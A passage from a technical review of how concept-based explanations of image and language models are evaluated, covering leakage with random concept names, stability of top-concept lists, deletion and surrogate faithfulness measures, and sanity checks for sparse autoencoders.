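To compare models fairly, they used the number of contributing concepts (NCC), which is the average number of concepts needed to cover 95% of the total contribution to a class score, ignoring plus and minus signs. In the lagoon example, the count for "natural lake" would be 5, because the four largest contributions cover only 90%. With random names, VLG-CBM roughly matched the original network's 76.7% accuracy at an NCC of about 1.5. By the usual standards, this would be an excellent bottleneck model because it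 is accurate and its explanations are very short.

When De Santis and colleagues had the detector look for every concept in every image, accuracy fell substantially with both random and real names. Models with few concepts were again less accurate than models with many. At low NCC, real names did slightly better than random ones, reaching 69.1% accuracy at an NCC of 5. De Santis and colleagues estimate that labelling every image in ImageNet this way would take about 300 days on a single graphics processor.

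Even with this correction, VLG-CBM's concept scores agreed poorly with the detector's labels on new images. The average AUROC was 62.0%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the worst tenth of the concepts averaged 45.6%. With scores this poor, a classifier that relied only on what the concept names describe seems unlikely to identify the correct species out of 200 in 69% of images. Mistakes in the detector's labels for the new images would also lower the AUROC, so they may account for part of the disagreement.

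### Do the proposed limits stop leakage?

The usual defence is to let each prediction depend on only a few concepts. Rewriting a classifier as WP⁺ normally requires a nonzero weight for nearly every concept, so a strong penalty on the weights makes the rewriting impossible. Wang and Paschke's results support this. With 60 random phrases on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 84.5% to 70.0% and then to 37.3% as they raised the penalty from 0.1 to 0.5 and then to 0.8. A separate experiment with real concepts and a penalty of 0.8 reached 85.9% accuracy with about five concepts per class. The two experiments did not use identical penalties or the same number of concepts, but these differences probably don't explain such a large gap in accuracy.

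De Santis and colleagues found a smaller benefit with their own method, M-CBM, which is designed so that concept scores depend on the concepts' names. It extracts features from an existing network with an SAE and has GPT-4.1 name them. GPT-4.1 then labels about 1,000 images per concept by whether the named thing is present. A new concept layer learns to predict those labels, so a bad name should produce a bad concept.

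On CUB, M-CBM reached 73.7% accuracy at an NCC of 5. Real concept names gave clearly higher accuracy than random ones at NCCs between 3 and 5, but random names did about as well at an NCC of 10 or more. Even at low NCC, random names gave far higher accuracy than guessing. Ten concepts per prediction is few enough that a reader could easily consider the explanation concise and trustworthy.

Sparsity is also less restrictive when the model can choose its few concepts from a long list. Among 2,500 random directions in a 512-dimensional space, the one closest to a given class's weight vector would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with that vector, compared with about 0.04 for an ordinary direction. Training selects the directions that happen to align well, and a few of them together can carry useful information.

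Another proposal is to select a small set of concepts in advance. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the features of an SAE and trains an opaque model, the teacher, to do the task. It then adds concepts one at a time, choosing the one that best accounts for the part of the teacher's output that the current set fails to reproduce. Across six image datasets, the final sets averaged 145 concepts and came within 0.4 percentage points of the teacher's accuracy.

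Stammer and colleagues argue that leakage is bounded because each concept is a single non-negative number, and that restricting concepts to on or off reduces it further, but the bound is loose. Each random phrase in Wang and Paschke's experiment also supplied a single number per image, and 64 of them were enough for 90% accuracy on ten classes. Even ten on/off concepts can form 1,024 combinations. In AnyBottle's tests, choosing features at random instead of by the teacher's errors required 231 concepts on average and left accuracy only 2.1 points below the teacher's. These were SAE features, not meaningless directions, so the test doesn't measure leakage, but it suggests that high accuracy doesn't depend on finding exactly the right concepts. The stronger argument for a small set is that a person can check all of it, which Stammer and colleagues recommend because the method copies whatever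 shortcuts the teacher takes.

Wang and Paschke's own solution, the Concept Flow Model, divides the decision into steps. For CIFAR-10, its first step separates animals from vehicles, and later steps separate domesticated animals from others and cats from dogs. Each step has its own concepts and weights. Apart from a correction factor for each class, the probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path:

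P(cat) = P(animal) × P(domesticated, given animal) × P(cat, given domesticated)

A concept such as "side doors" can then help rule out vehicles but cannot help separate cats from dogs. In the ordinary flat model, "side doors" and "vehicle body paint" were among the most active concepts for a cat. The table compares the two designs with the same total number of concepts, and in both designs the real concepts come from a language model.

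| Dataset | Concepts | Flat, random | Flat, real | Stepwise, random | Stepwise, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 76.5% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 62.0% | 72.3% |
| UCF-101 (human actions) | 202 | 79.2% | 84.6% | 72.8% | 84.6% |
| CUB | 400 | 52.2% | 65.1% | 47.1% | 65.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 400 | 68.8% | 69.9% | 64.9% | 70.8% |

The stepwise design widens the gap between real and random concepts on every dataset without making the real ones less accurate. But the stepwise model keeps most of its accuracy even with random phrases, losing only six points on TinyImageNet. The wider gap is also largely due to how few phrases each step gets, about 15 when 60 are divided among four steps. When Wang and Paschke gave every step 64 random phrases, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 88.9%, almost the same as the flat model's 89.7% with 64. This is consistent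 with their theory, which predicts that a model with m steps needs about m times as many random concepts as a flat one.

The design also doesn't keep unrelated concepts out of explanations. The model correctly classified a photograph of a weightlifter doing a clean and jerk, but the most active concepts in the first step included "standing musician posture" and "child-sized cleaning tool". Wang and Paschke suspect that the cleaning tool concept comes from the word "clean" in the name of the lift.

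Tapli and colleagues attribute the accuracy of models with meaningless concept names to two consecutive linear layers, which are mathematically equivalent to one. They added a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, inside the layer that predicts the concept scores. On ImageNet100, replacing relevant concepts with random strings lowered this model's accuracy by about 25 points, while the purely linear model lost almost nothing. This is an improvement, but the ReLU model's accuracy with relevant concepts was 85.5%, so it still reached about 60% with random strings, compared with 1% for guessing. The scores can still carry information unrelated to their names, even though the ReLU prevents the layers from merging into a single matrix.

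### A name-swap check

These experiments suggest a check that anyone who trains a bottleneck model can run, provided that the names affect the scores:

1. Train the model with its real concepts and record its accuracy at a fixed small number of concepts per prediction, such as an NCC of 5.
2. Replace every name with a random one, keeping the number of concepts the same. Remove anything else that could reveal the original concept, such as example images.
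3. Compute or label the concept scores again from the new names, and retrain the concept layer and the classifier.
4. Compare the accuracies at the same small number of concepts, and repeat with several random lists.

The models with real and random names have to use the same number of concepts, because accuracy with random names rises with that number. The number also has to be small, because leakage can hide the difference at higher numbers, as it did for M-CBM from an NCC of 10. If the two models' accuracies are close, accuracy is no evidence that the real names are right. VLG-CBM with class-by-class labels clearly fails this test, and so does the flat model on CIFAR-10 with 60 concepts, where the real names raised accuracy by less than two points.

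A large gap means that the list of names as a whole carries information about the task, but it does not show that any single score tracks the concept it is named after. The score for "surfboard" might identify beaches better than the score for a random word only because it rises when the sea is present. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no systematic way to tell whether a model learned a concept as intended or through such a correlation.

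Tapli and colleagues offer another test, which needs no training. They measure how similar each image is to every concept, turn the 100 highest similarities into shares that add up to one, and calculate the entropy of those shares. Entropy is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum of 4.61 when all the shares are equal. On ImageNet100, the average entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for Roman law words and 4.57 for random strings. On CUB the difference was much smaller, at 4.31 for relevant concepts and 4.49 for Roman law words. The test can be used to flag a list of irrelevant concepts but not a false detection, because a concept that CLIP wrongly matches to an image stands out just as a correct one does.

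Neither test works directly on DN-CBM. Its predictions don't depend on the names, so the accuracy gap is zero whether the names are good or bad. To test "canoeing", one would have to make the predictions depend on the name, for example by having a multimodal model label images for canoeing and training a new concept layer on those labels, as M-CBM does. If the rebuilt model were no more accurate than one with random names, DN-CBM's original accuracy would be no reason to believe its explanations.

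## How much the top concepts change when the set-up changes

A ranked list of concepts is robust if it stays much the same under changes that should not matter, such as a new random seed, a regenerated vocabulary, another labelled dataset for fitting the explanation, or a slightly altered input. Robustness is easier to test than correctness because the test requires only a second list to compare with the first.

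### Measuring overlap

Let A and B be the sets of the k highest-ranked concepts from two runs. Their top-k overlap is the share of concepts that appear in both:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / k

Suppose two runs of a method explained the lagoon photograph as follows.

| Rank | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | canoeing | lake |
| 2 | lake | trees |
| 3 | trees | boating |
| 4 | reflection | sky |
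| 5 | sky | shore |

The lists share "lake", "trees" and "sky", so the top-5 overlap is 3/5 = 0.6. The top-1 overlap is 0, which matters more to a reader who looks mainly at the first reason. The measure ignores order within the top k and counts "canoeing" and "boating" as a complete mismatch.

Two random sets of five features from 8,192 would share 0.003 features on average, so almost any overlap is above chance. A more useful baseline is the overlap between the lists for two unrelated images, because words such as "sky" appear in many explanations.

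### A regenerated vocabulary

Label-Free CBM gets its concepts from GPT-3, whose answers vary from one request to the next. To reduce this variation, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, sent each request twice and combined the answers. They then regenerated the whole ImageNet concept set to see how much variation remained. After filtering, the new set had 4,380 concepts and the original had 4,523. Accuracy was 71.89% with the new set and averaged 71.95% over three training runs with the original. Those three runs had a standard deviation of 0.05 points, so retraining alone could explain most of the difference in accuracy.

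The explanations changed much more. Oikarinen and colleagues show both models' explanations for two randomly chosen images, and the concepts and contributions differ considerably. For one image, "wipes" and "toiletries" appear in both lists, but with different contributions. The researchers consider all the concepts relevant. They do not report a typical overlap, and two images are too few to estimate one. The experiment is old, but any method that samples its vocabulary from a language model has the same source of variation.

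Accuracy probably would not have revealed the change, because bottleneck models can be accurate even with random names. The final layer can also use many different sets of concepts, since it gives each class only 25 to 35 nonzero weights out of more than 4,000 concepts. Suppose "lake" and "water" had the same score c in every image. A classifier could then produce 0.8c with 0.8 × lake, 0.8 × water, or 0.3 × lake + 0.5 × water. All three would give the same predictions and the same penalty on the sum of the weights. Real scores differ slightly, so training favours whichever concept fits a little better, and a small change in the vocabulary or the data can change which concept that is.

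Peirone and colleagues also changed the vocabulary of GRACE, their method for decomposing embeddings into words, from 18,490 concepts from ImageNet captions to 15,000 from LAION captions. They concluded that GRACE is robust to the choice of vocabulary. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 48.0% to 47.4%, but accuracy on a set of flower photographs fell from 32.1% to 25.1%. These figures measure the accuracy of the rebuilt embeddings, so they do not show whether each image kept the same top concepts.

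### Another dataset for fitting the explanation

Some methods explain a trained classifier using separate images in which people have labelled the concepts. In the simplest version, a regression predicts the classifier's output from the labels, and the concepts with the largest weights become the explanation. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) did this twice for the same scene classifier, once with the labelled dataset ADE20k and once with Pascal. The table gives the top concepts for four of the ten randomly selected scenes they report.

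| Scene | Fitted on ADE20k | Fitted on Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

The two lists share one concept for eight of the ten scenes and none for the other two, an average overlap of 0.16 with k = 5. The classifier was the same each time, so the difference comes entirely from the fitting data. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images, so "dog" as a reason for "corn field" may reflect Pascal more than the classifier. These lists explain whole classes, and the overlap could be different for single images.

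Two other methods had the same problem. NetDissect, which labels individual neurons, gave 60 of 123 neurons very different labels depending on the dataset. It labelled one neuron "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. TCAV represents each concept as a direction in the classifier's internal features. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the directions from the two datasets for each of 32 concepts and found an average cosine similarity below 0.1, although each direction detected its concept well in its own dataset. This is probably because a direction also captures things that often appear with the concept, as the "surfboard" direction captured the sea, and those things differ between datasets.

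Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend fitting explanations on images similar to the classifier's training data. This should help, but few datasets have concept labels, and researchers have mostly used whichever ones do.

### Giving weakly supported concepts less weight

If a dataset contains hardly any dogs, it provides little evidence about whether dogs matter to a classifier. Ordinary regression still returns a number. Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, introduced a method called U-ACE that estimates an error for each concept's activation and shrinks the importance of concepts with large errors. For a concept and an image, the activation m and its error s are

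m = cos θ cos α

s = sin θ sin α

Here θ is the angle between CLIP's embeddings of the image and of the concept's name. The better the classifier's own features can reproduce CLIP's scores for the concept across the dataset, the smaller the angle α. The activation is exactly CLIP's cosine similarity when α is 0 and falls to zero when α is 90 degrees.

Ordinary regression can give large weights to irrelevant concepts, as an example from the theoretical analysis of U-ACE shows. Let u be the quantity that determines the classifier's output and v an unrelated quantity. Two concepts have the scores 0.02u + 0.98v and 0.01u + 0.99v, so neither contains much information about u. Regression nevertheless gives them weights of 99 and −98, because this combination cancels v and leaves exactly u. If the second concept's score changes slightly, to 0.03u + 0.97v, the weights become −97 and 98. An irrelevant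 concept therefore ranks first in both cases, but which one depends on a tiny change in a score. In the original case, U-ACE would give both concepts an importance of about 0.01 or less.

Piratla and colleagues repeated the comparison between ADE20k and Pascal with 50 scenes and 730 concepts. They scored each concept by its rank divided by the number of concepts, and averaged the change in this score over the important concepts. The average change was 0.19 for U-ACE, 0.32 and 0.33 for two methods based on bottleneck models, and 0.41 for both TCAV and regression on human labels. U-ACE was the most stable, but its important concepts still moved about 140 places on average in the list of 730.

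U-ACE also produced fewer odd concepts. The other two CLIP-based methods ranked "sweater" among the ten most important concepts for a tree farm and "candlestick" among the ten for a runway. Piratla and colleagues measured quality by closeness to the regression on human labels, and U-ACE did well on that measure too. But that regression is a questionable standard, since it moved by 0.41 when the dataset changed.

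When U-ACE gives a rare concept low importance, the classifier may ignore the concept or the data may be insufficient to tell, so an explanation should show the uncertainty next to the score. U-ACE also doesn't account for CLIP's mistakes, which Piratla and colleagues leave to future work. If CLIP scores "surfboard" highly for every picture of the sea and the classifier's features can reproduce those scores, the estimated error will still be small.

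### Another training run

DN-CBM's features come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and retraining one can produce different features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) measured how the features change with the amount of training data. They trained SAEs on the internal activations of three language models, using between 5 million and 500 million tokens (words or parts of words). They then paired the features of each smaller-data SAE one-to-one with those of the SAE trained on 500 million tokens.

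For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, only 2% of features had a close match after training on 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Yet the reconstructions at 50 million were nearly as good as at 500 million. Feature descriptions were sometimes even more accurate for the SAEs trained on less data, so an accurate description doesn't guarantee that another run would find the same feature. Ghosh and colleagues prove that more data makes the features converge under certain conditions, including that only one best set of features exists. If several sets are equally good, even unlimited data may not make the features agree.

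Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds learn substantially different features. Lan and colleagues found that the spaces these features span are nonetheless similar. Gerasimov and colleagues reconciled the two results by showing that the unstable features carry little information for reconstruction or prediction, and that they cluster in small subspaces that recur between runs. Two runs may therefore describe the same content with different sets of directions.

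### Deleting one concept

A list can also be fragile because too much depends on a single entry. To test this, Peirone and colleagues used concept weights from SpLiCE and GRACE to measure how similar two videos are. They set one concept's weight to zero, as if the method had missed it, rescaled the others and measured again. Although the videos still had the same location, main subject and objects, SpLiCE's similarity score dropped sharply, while GRACE's barely changed.

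This is because SpLiCE puts more of its weight on the first few concepts. Suppose two videos have identical concept weights that add up to 1, and their similarity is the sum, over all concepts, of the smaller of the two weights, so it starts at 1. Deleting a concept with a weight of 0.6 from one video lowers the similarity to 0.4, whereas deleting one of five equally weighted concepts lowers it only to 0.8.

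Spreading the weight across concepts protects a similarity score against a single error, but it doesn't make the individual concepts more accurate. If one concept dominates an image, the score should drop a lot when that concept is deleted. Peirone and colleagues show only a few pairs of videos and give no average. In their main comparison, they also use different distance measures for the two methods' weights. If they did so here too, the sizes of the drops are not directly comparable.

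### A slightly altered input

Most of the evidence on altered inputs comes from language models. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini write 50 versions of each short text in a set, each with one word replaced by a synonym. On average, only 66% to 73% of the most active SAE features stayed the same, depending on the model and the SAE. But the replacements never switched off any of the five features that were strongest in the original text, so they mainly affected features further down the list.

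Deliberate attacks changed the features far more. Li and colleagues used an algorithm that searches for the most disruptive replacement for a single token. It reduced the overlap with the original features to roughly 20% to 30%, about the same as the overlap between unrelated texts in their tests. In one example, only two of the original five strongest features stayed in the top five. Attacks meant to switch off one particular feature succeeded about 90% of the time.

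The language model's activations and output seemed to change much less. For each dataset, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations to detect one property of the text, such as whether a request was harmful. After the attacks, these classifiers missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often. The model's summaries of the texts also rarely mentioned the inserted token. These results show that the main topic survived, but testing one property per text is a coarse check. The activations may have changed in other ways that the SAE features correctly reflected. Most of the texts had fewer than 20 tokens, so replacing even one token changed a noticeable part of the input.

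Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, identified one cause of such instability. They studied TopK SAEs, which keep the k features with the highest scores for each input and set the rest to zero. A feature just above the cutoff can be set to zero because another feature's score rises slightly. In their largest SAE for GPT-2, common features stayed active in 95.6% of paraphrases, but rare features, which are normally active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, stayed active in only 58.5%. Among the active features closest to the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it. Raising k from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction but made rare features less stable.

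An extra training penalty that keeps features above their competitors raised the figure for rare features from 46.7% to 55.5% on new texts, but it did not help on the larger model Gemma 2 9B. Some dropouts may be correct. Huang and colleagues point out that a rare feature may track a particular wording that the paraphrase removes.

When concepts are ranked by activation, the top ones should usually be far enough above the cutoff to stay active. This is less likely when they are ranked by contribution, because a barely active feature with a large class weight can come first. DN-CBM's SAE has no fixed k, so its features can't drop out in this way, though weak activations can still fall to zero.

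An equivalent test for the lagoon photograph would be to crop or brighten it slightly and record the class score and the top concepts. Suppose the +1.80 contribution from "canoeing" disappears while the score for "natural lake" stays the same. Because DN-CBM's contributions add up exactly to the score, the other contributions must have risen by 1.80 in total, and the new list would show which concepts replaced "canoeing".

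### What an unstable list shows

The top concepts can change without either list being wrong. Two people might describe the lagoon as "lake, trees" and "water, forest", and both would be right. If two concepts are so closely correlated that a classifier can use either, the question of which one it used may have no answer. The seed studies support this view, at least for language models, because the spaces that the features span vary less between seeds than the features themselves.

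Readers usually see a single list, so they can't tell which entries would appear again in another run. Concepts that are interchangeable for prediction can also mean very different things to a reader. For example, "lake" and "canoeing" might support the same prediction equally well for a photograph that shows a lake but no canoeing. Someone who read "canoeing" might expect the classifier to fail on lakes without canoes, which could be wrong.

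A practical remedy is to repeat the whole procedure, perhaps ten times, and report how often each concept reached the top five. A reader would learn much more from "lake, 10 of 10" and "canoeing, 3 of 10" than from two contributions from one run. The count should group near-synonyms, because otherwise "boating" and "canoeing" would each look rarer than the idea they share. Retraining the SAE and the final layer takes little compute compared with training CLIP.

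A method that returned "object, colour, light, background, shape" for every image would have perfect overlap between runs but explain nothing. Tests of robustness should therefore also report the overlap between unrelated images, which ought to be low. Even a method that passes both tests can be consistently wrong. If "canoeing" topped the list in all ten runs, a quirk of one SAE would be an unlikely cause, but the result could still come from any association CLIP has learned between lakes and canoes, because all ten runs would use the same CLIP embeddings.

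## Checking that the listed concepts account for the model's output

A list of concepts that is the same in every run may still have little to do with the prediction. Researchers test for this by removing the listed concepts and checking whether the output changes, or by trying to reproduce the output from the explanation alone.

### Removing the top concepts

A deletion test sets the highest-ranked concepts to zero, one after another, and records the class score each time. An insertion test starts with every concept at zero and restores them in the same order. If the ranking is good, the score falls quickly in the deletion test and rises quickly in the insertion test.

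Comprehensiveness and sufficiency express this as numbers for the top k concepts. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, average the following over images:

comprehensiveness = (full score − score without the top k) / |full score|

sufficiency = (full score − score with only the top k) / |full score|

High comprehensiveness means that the class loses much of its score without the concepts. Sufficiency has a confusing name, because a low value means that the concepts are enough by themselves. In the lagoon example, "natural lake" has a full score of 3.45, which gives these values:

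| k | Top concepts | Score without them | Comprehensiveness | Score with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | canoeing | 1.65 | 0.52 | 1.80 | 0.48 |
| 2 | canoeing, lake | 0.45 | 0.87 | 3.00 | 0.13 |
| 3 | canoeing, lake, trees | −0.30 | 1.09 | 3.75 | −0.09 |

At k = 3, the values fall outside the range from 0 to 1. "Beach" lowers the score for "natural lake", so the three positive concepts alone give a higher score than all five together.

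In every row the two measures add up to 1, because the class score is a sum. For the same reason, removing concepts in order of contribution lowers the score as fast as any order can. A deletion test of DN-CBM's last layer therefore can't fail, whatever its features respond to. The test is more informative when a method has to estimate importance, or when the concepts feed into further non-linear layers.

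Zhu and Luo trained one sparse autoencoder, with a shared dictionary, on features from three image networks and passed the rebuilt features to a linear classifier. With only the ten highest-ranked shared concepts, the classifier chose the same class as with the full dictionary for 62% to 88% of images, depending on the network. Without those ten, it did so for 26% to 48%. A dictionary of random vectors did worse on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. But the rebuilt features captured only about 60% of the variance in the originals, and the test compares only the classifier's answers on rebuilt features, so it doesn't show that ten concepts account for its answers on the original features.

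### Two objections to deletion

Kumar and Ahuja (2025) argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that deletion tests do not properly measure faithfulness. Among methods that discover concepts in a trained network without labels, they found almost as many ways of deleting a concept as there were methods. ACE paints the relevant pixels grey, MCD fills them in, CDISCO sets some of the network's weights to zero in one of its two tests, and CRAFT sets the concept's activation to zero and rebuilds the features. Because the tests differ, the methods' published scores are not comparable.

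One objection to setting something to zero is that this may not remove the concept, or may remove other concepts with it. Another is that the altered input may be unlike anything the network saw in training, and a highly non-linear network can behave unpredictably on such inputs.

The earlier two-number example, in which the "surfboard" direction was (1, 0.90), shows both problems. An empty sea has the embedding (0, 1), and removing the part along the "surfboard" direction leaves (−0.50, 0.55). The edit was meant to remove a surfboard, but it removed almost half of the sea value. It also produced a surfboard value of −0.50, although every real picture in the example has either 0 or 1. If a classifier's score for "beach" then fell, we could not tell whether the surfboard, the sea or the strange embedding was responsible.

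Explanation methods that use unrealistic inputs can also be deliberately misled. Kumar and Ahuja cite an attack in which researchers hid a model's reliance on undesirable features from these methods by changing how the model behaved on such inputs. Realistic edits would avoid this, but they require a good model of what real inputs look like.

The second objection is weaker in the setting Kumar and Ahuja study, a network's final linear layer, because a linear layer responds to an odd embedding in the same predictable way as to a normal one. Deletion is riskier in pixels or in earlier layers, where many non-linear steps follow. It can also understate importance there, since a network that can use either "lake" or "water" may lose little when only one is deleted.

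### Removing "glasses" from photographs of faces

An experiment with SpLiCE provides a good case for deletion. Bhalla and colleagues decomposed photographs of celebrity faces from CelebA and set the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero. They then tested two tasks, recognising whether a person wears glasses and classifying the person's gender. For each, they used both CLIP's zero-shot classification and a linear classifier trained on the word weights.

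| Classifier | Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Glasses | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Zero-shot | Gender | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Trained linear | Glasses | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Trained linear | Gender | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The edit mainly hurt performance on the task that the words describe. If it had simply produced embeddings that CLIP handles badly, performance on the gender task should have dropped too. The second task therefore partly addresses the objection about unrealistic inputs, which an ordinary deletion test can't do because it lacks this comparison.

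The experiment also supports the name. People labelled which faces have glasses, so accuracy could fall this much only if the deleted weights tracked real glasses. An equivalent test for "canoeing" would delete the feature and measure how well a classifier still recognises canoes and lakes. If recognition of lakes fell more, the feature would probably need a different name.

It is less clear how completely the edit removed the information. If half the faces had glasses, guessing would give 0.50, and the remaining accuracies of 0.69 and 0.59 would mean that other words still carried some of that information. The result also depends on deleting the weights after the decomposition. If Bhalla and colleagues had deleted the words from the vocabulary first, "sunglasses" or "optician" might have taken over their weight, as "animal" did when "tiger" disappeared.

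### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

Surrogate measures do not change the input. A surrogate is a function that predicts the model's output from the explanation alone, and the measure is the average difference between the surrogate's output and the model's.

Kumar and Ahuja set three requirements for such a measure. The surrogate should be simple, because it represents the reasoning a reader would have to do to get from the explanation to the prediction. It should use every part of the explanation, including the importance scores. The error should cover all classes, not just the predicted one.

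Their own measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), multiplies each concept's activation p by its importance α and adds up the results for each class:

ŷ = α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + … + αₖpₖ

The surrogate computes a sum and has no parameters to train. DN-CBM's classifier computes the same kind of sum, so a complete DN-CBM explanation would match the model's output exactly. SURF is meant for methods that explain an existing network and must work out each concept's importance separately.

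SURF reports two errors, both averaged over images. For C classes with scores y and probabilities p, they are:

score error = (|y₁ − ŷ₁| + … + |y_C − ŷ_C|) / C

probability error = ½ (|p₁ − p̂₁| + … + |p_C − p̂_C|)

The probability error runs from 0 to 1 and is easy to compare across networks, but it depends mainly on the most likely classes. The score error counts every class equally, though its size depends on the scale of a network's scores.

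To see why all classes matter, suppose a reader of the lagoon explanation gets only "canoeing", "lake" and "trees", with their contributions to both classes.

| | "Natural lake" | "Lagoon" | Probability of "natural lake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 3.45 | 3.22 | 56% |
| Surrogate with three concepts | 3.75 | 1.80 | 88% |

The surrogate picks the right class and comes within 9% of that class's score, so a measure based only on the predicted class would rate the short list highly. But the score error is (0.30 + 1.42) / 2 = 0.86 and the probability error is 0.32. A reader of the short list would think the model was confident when it was nearly undecided. Most of the error comes from leaving out "beach".

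### Randomising the explanation

Measures of faithfulness are hard to test because nobody knows how faithful a real explanation is, except where an experimenter has planted the cue. Kumar and Ahuja therefore made explanations worse on purpose and checked whether the measures gave them worse scores.

The idea has a well-known precedent in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), where Adebayo and colleagues tested explanation methods by replacing the weights of trained image networks with random ones. Some heat-map methods still produced almost the same picture, so they could not have been showing what the networks had learned. Kumar and Ahuja instead randomised the explanation to test the measures.

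The experiment used a ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained to recognise the 101 kinds of object in the Caltech-101 dataset. The first explanation was exact because it was copied from the network's last layer. Each class had one concept, whose direction was the class's weight vector scaled to length one and whose importance was the vector's original length. The second explanation had the same directions, but importances drawn at random between 0 and 1. The third had random directions as well as random importances.

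Kumar and Ahuja compared SURF with two older surrogate measures. ICE-Eval rebuilds the network's features from the concept activations and passes them to the original last layer. C-SHAP-Eval does the same, but trains a small neural network to rebuild the features. They trained two versions of this small network with different loss functions. The table gives each surrogate's probability error, and then how often it predicted the same class as the model.

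| Surrogate | Exact explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-SHAP-Eval, cross-entropy loss | 0.865 (9.0%) | 0.865 (9.0%) | 0.125 (97.6%) |
| C-SHAP-Eval, L1 loss | 0.883 (6.1%) | 0.883 (6.1%) | 0.883 (6.1%) |
| ICE-Eval | 0.000 (100%) | 0.000 (100%) | 0.882 (3.3%) |
| SURF | 0.000 (100%) | 0.862 (97.5%) | 0.883 (1.3%) |

ICE-Eval gave a perfect score to an explanation with random importances because it doesn't use the importances. Its score did change when the directions were random. The cross-entropy version of C-SHAP-Eval rated the exact explanation as very poor and the random one as good. The surrogate has about a million trained parameters, so it can learn to get the answer from whatever numbers it receives, much as classifiers did with random names in bottleneck models.

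The surrogate in C-SHAP-Eval probably did not train reliably, since it chose the right class 9% of the time from exact concepts and 97.6% of the time from random ones. Kumar and Ahuja started with a learning rate of 0.1, about a hundred times the usual default for their training algorithm. Better settings might have produced more sensible scores, but a measure that depends on such settings is hard to trust.

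SURF reacted to both kinds of damage, but its perfect score in the first column was guaranteed because the exact explanation consists of the last layer's weights, which SURF combines in the same way as that layer does. The second column is more useful. There, the surrogate still chose the model's class for 97.5% of images while most of the probability was wrong, which a check of the top class alone would have missed. Kumar and Ahuja did not run deletion tests through the same control, so the control provides no evidence against deletion tests.

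### How popular methods scored

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to score seven methods on the same ResNet-50, with five concepts per class. The rank correlation in the table measures how closely the surrogate's ordering of all 101 classes matches the model's. A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Explanation | Probability error | Same top class | Rank correlation |
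|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% | 0.005 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.366 |
| Everything random (from the control) | 0.883 | 1.3% | 0.00 |

CRAFT and ConceptSHAP did no better than random explanations on probability error, and CDISCO did worse. CRAFT's surrogate still chose the right class nine times out of ten, so its concepts contain relevant information. SURF may be somewhat unfair to CRAFT, which calculates importance with a sensitivity analysis, because those values are not guaranteed to work as multipliers. But a wrong overall scale would not affect the rank correlation, which was also very low.

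One reason Kumar and Ahuja give is that most of these methods learn each class's concepts only from images of that class. The concepts for "crocodile" are then used to score photographs of chairs, which they were never fitted to. Another reason is that ICE, MCD and HU-MCD reproduce the scores fully only with a leftover term that has no meaning and users never see.

The sparse autoencoder also had the lowest probability error on two other networks, but the error was not always low. On the older VGG11 network, it was 0.567, and the surrogate chose the model's class for only 62.4% of images. For a network that estimates age from faces, the autoencoder's surrogate was off by 3.67 years on average.

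Adding concepts did not reliably help. CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved only slightly or became worse, while MCD and HU-MCD improved and then levelled off. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both had few concepts, although a deletion test in the HU-MCD paper had favoured it. So the choice between a deletion test and a surrogate can change which method looks better.

### Are trained sparse autoencoders better than random ones?

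Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, applied randomisation to the SAE itself. They worked with language models, mainly Gemma 2 2B, and compared normal SAEs with three restricted versions:

- In the frozen decoder version, the dictionary vectors stay at their random starting values and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- In the frozen encoder version, random weights determine what each feature responds to, and the SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the dictionary.
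- In the soft-frozen version, the dictionary vectors can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

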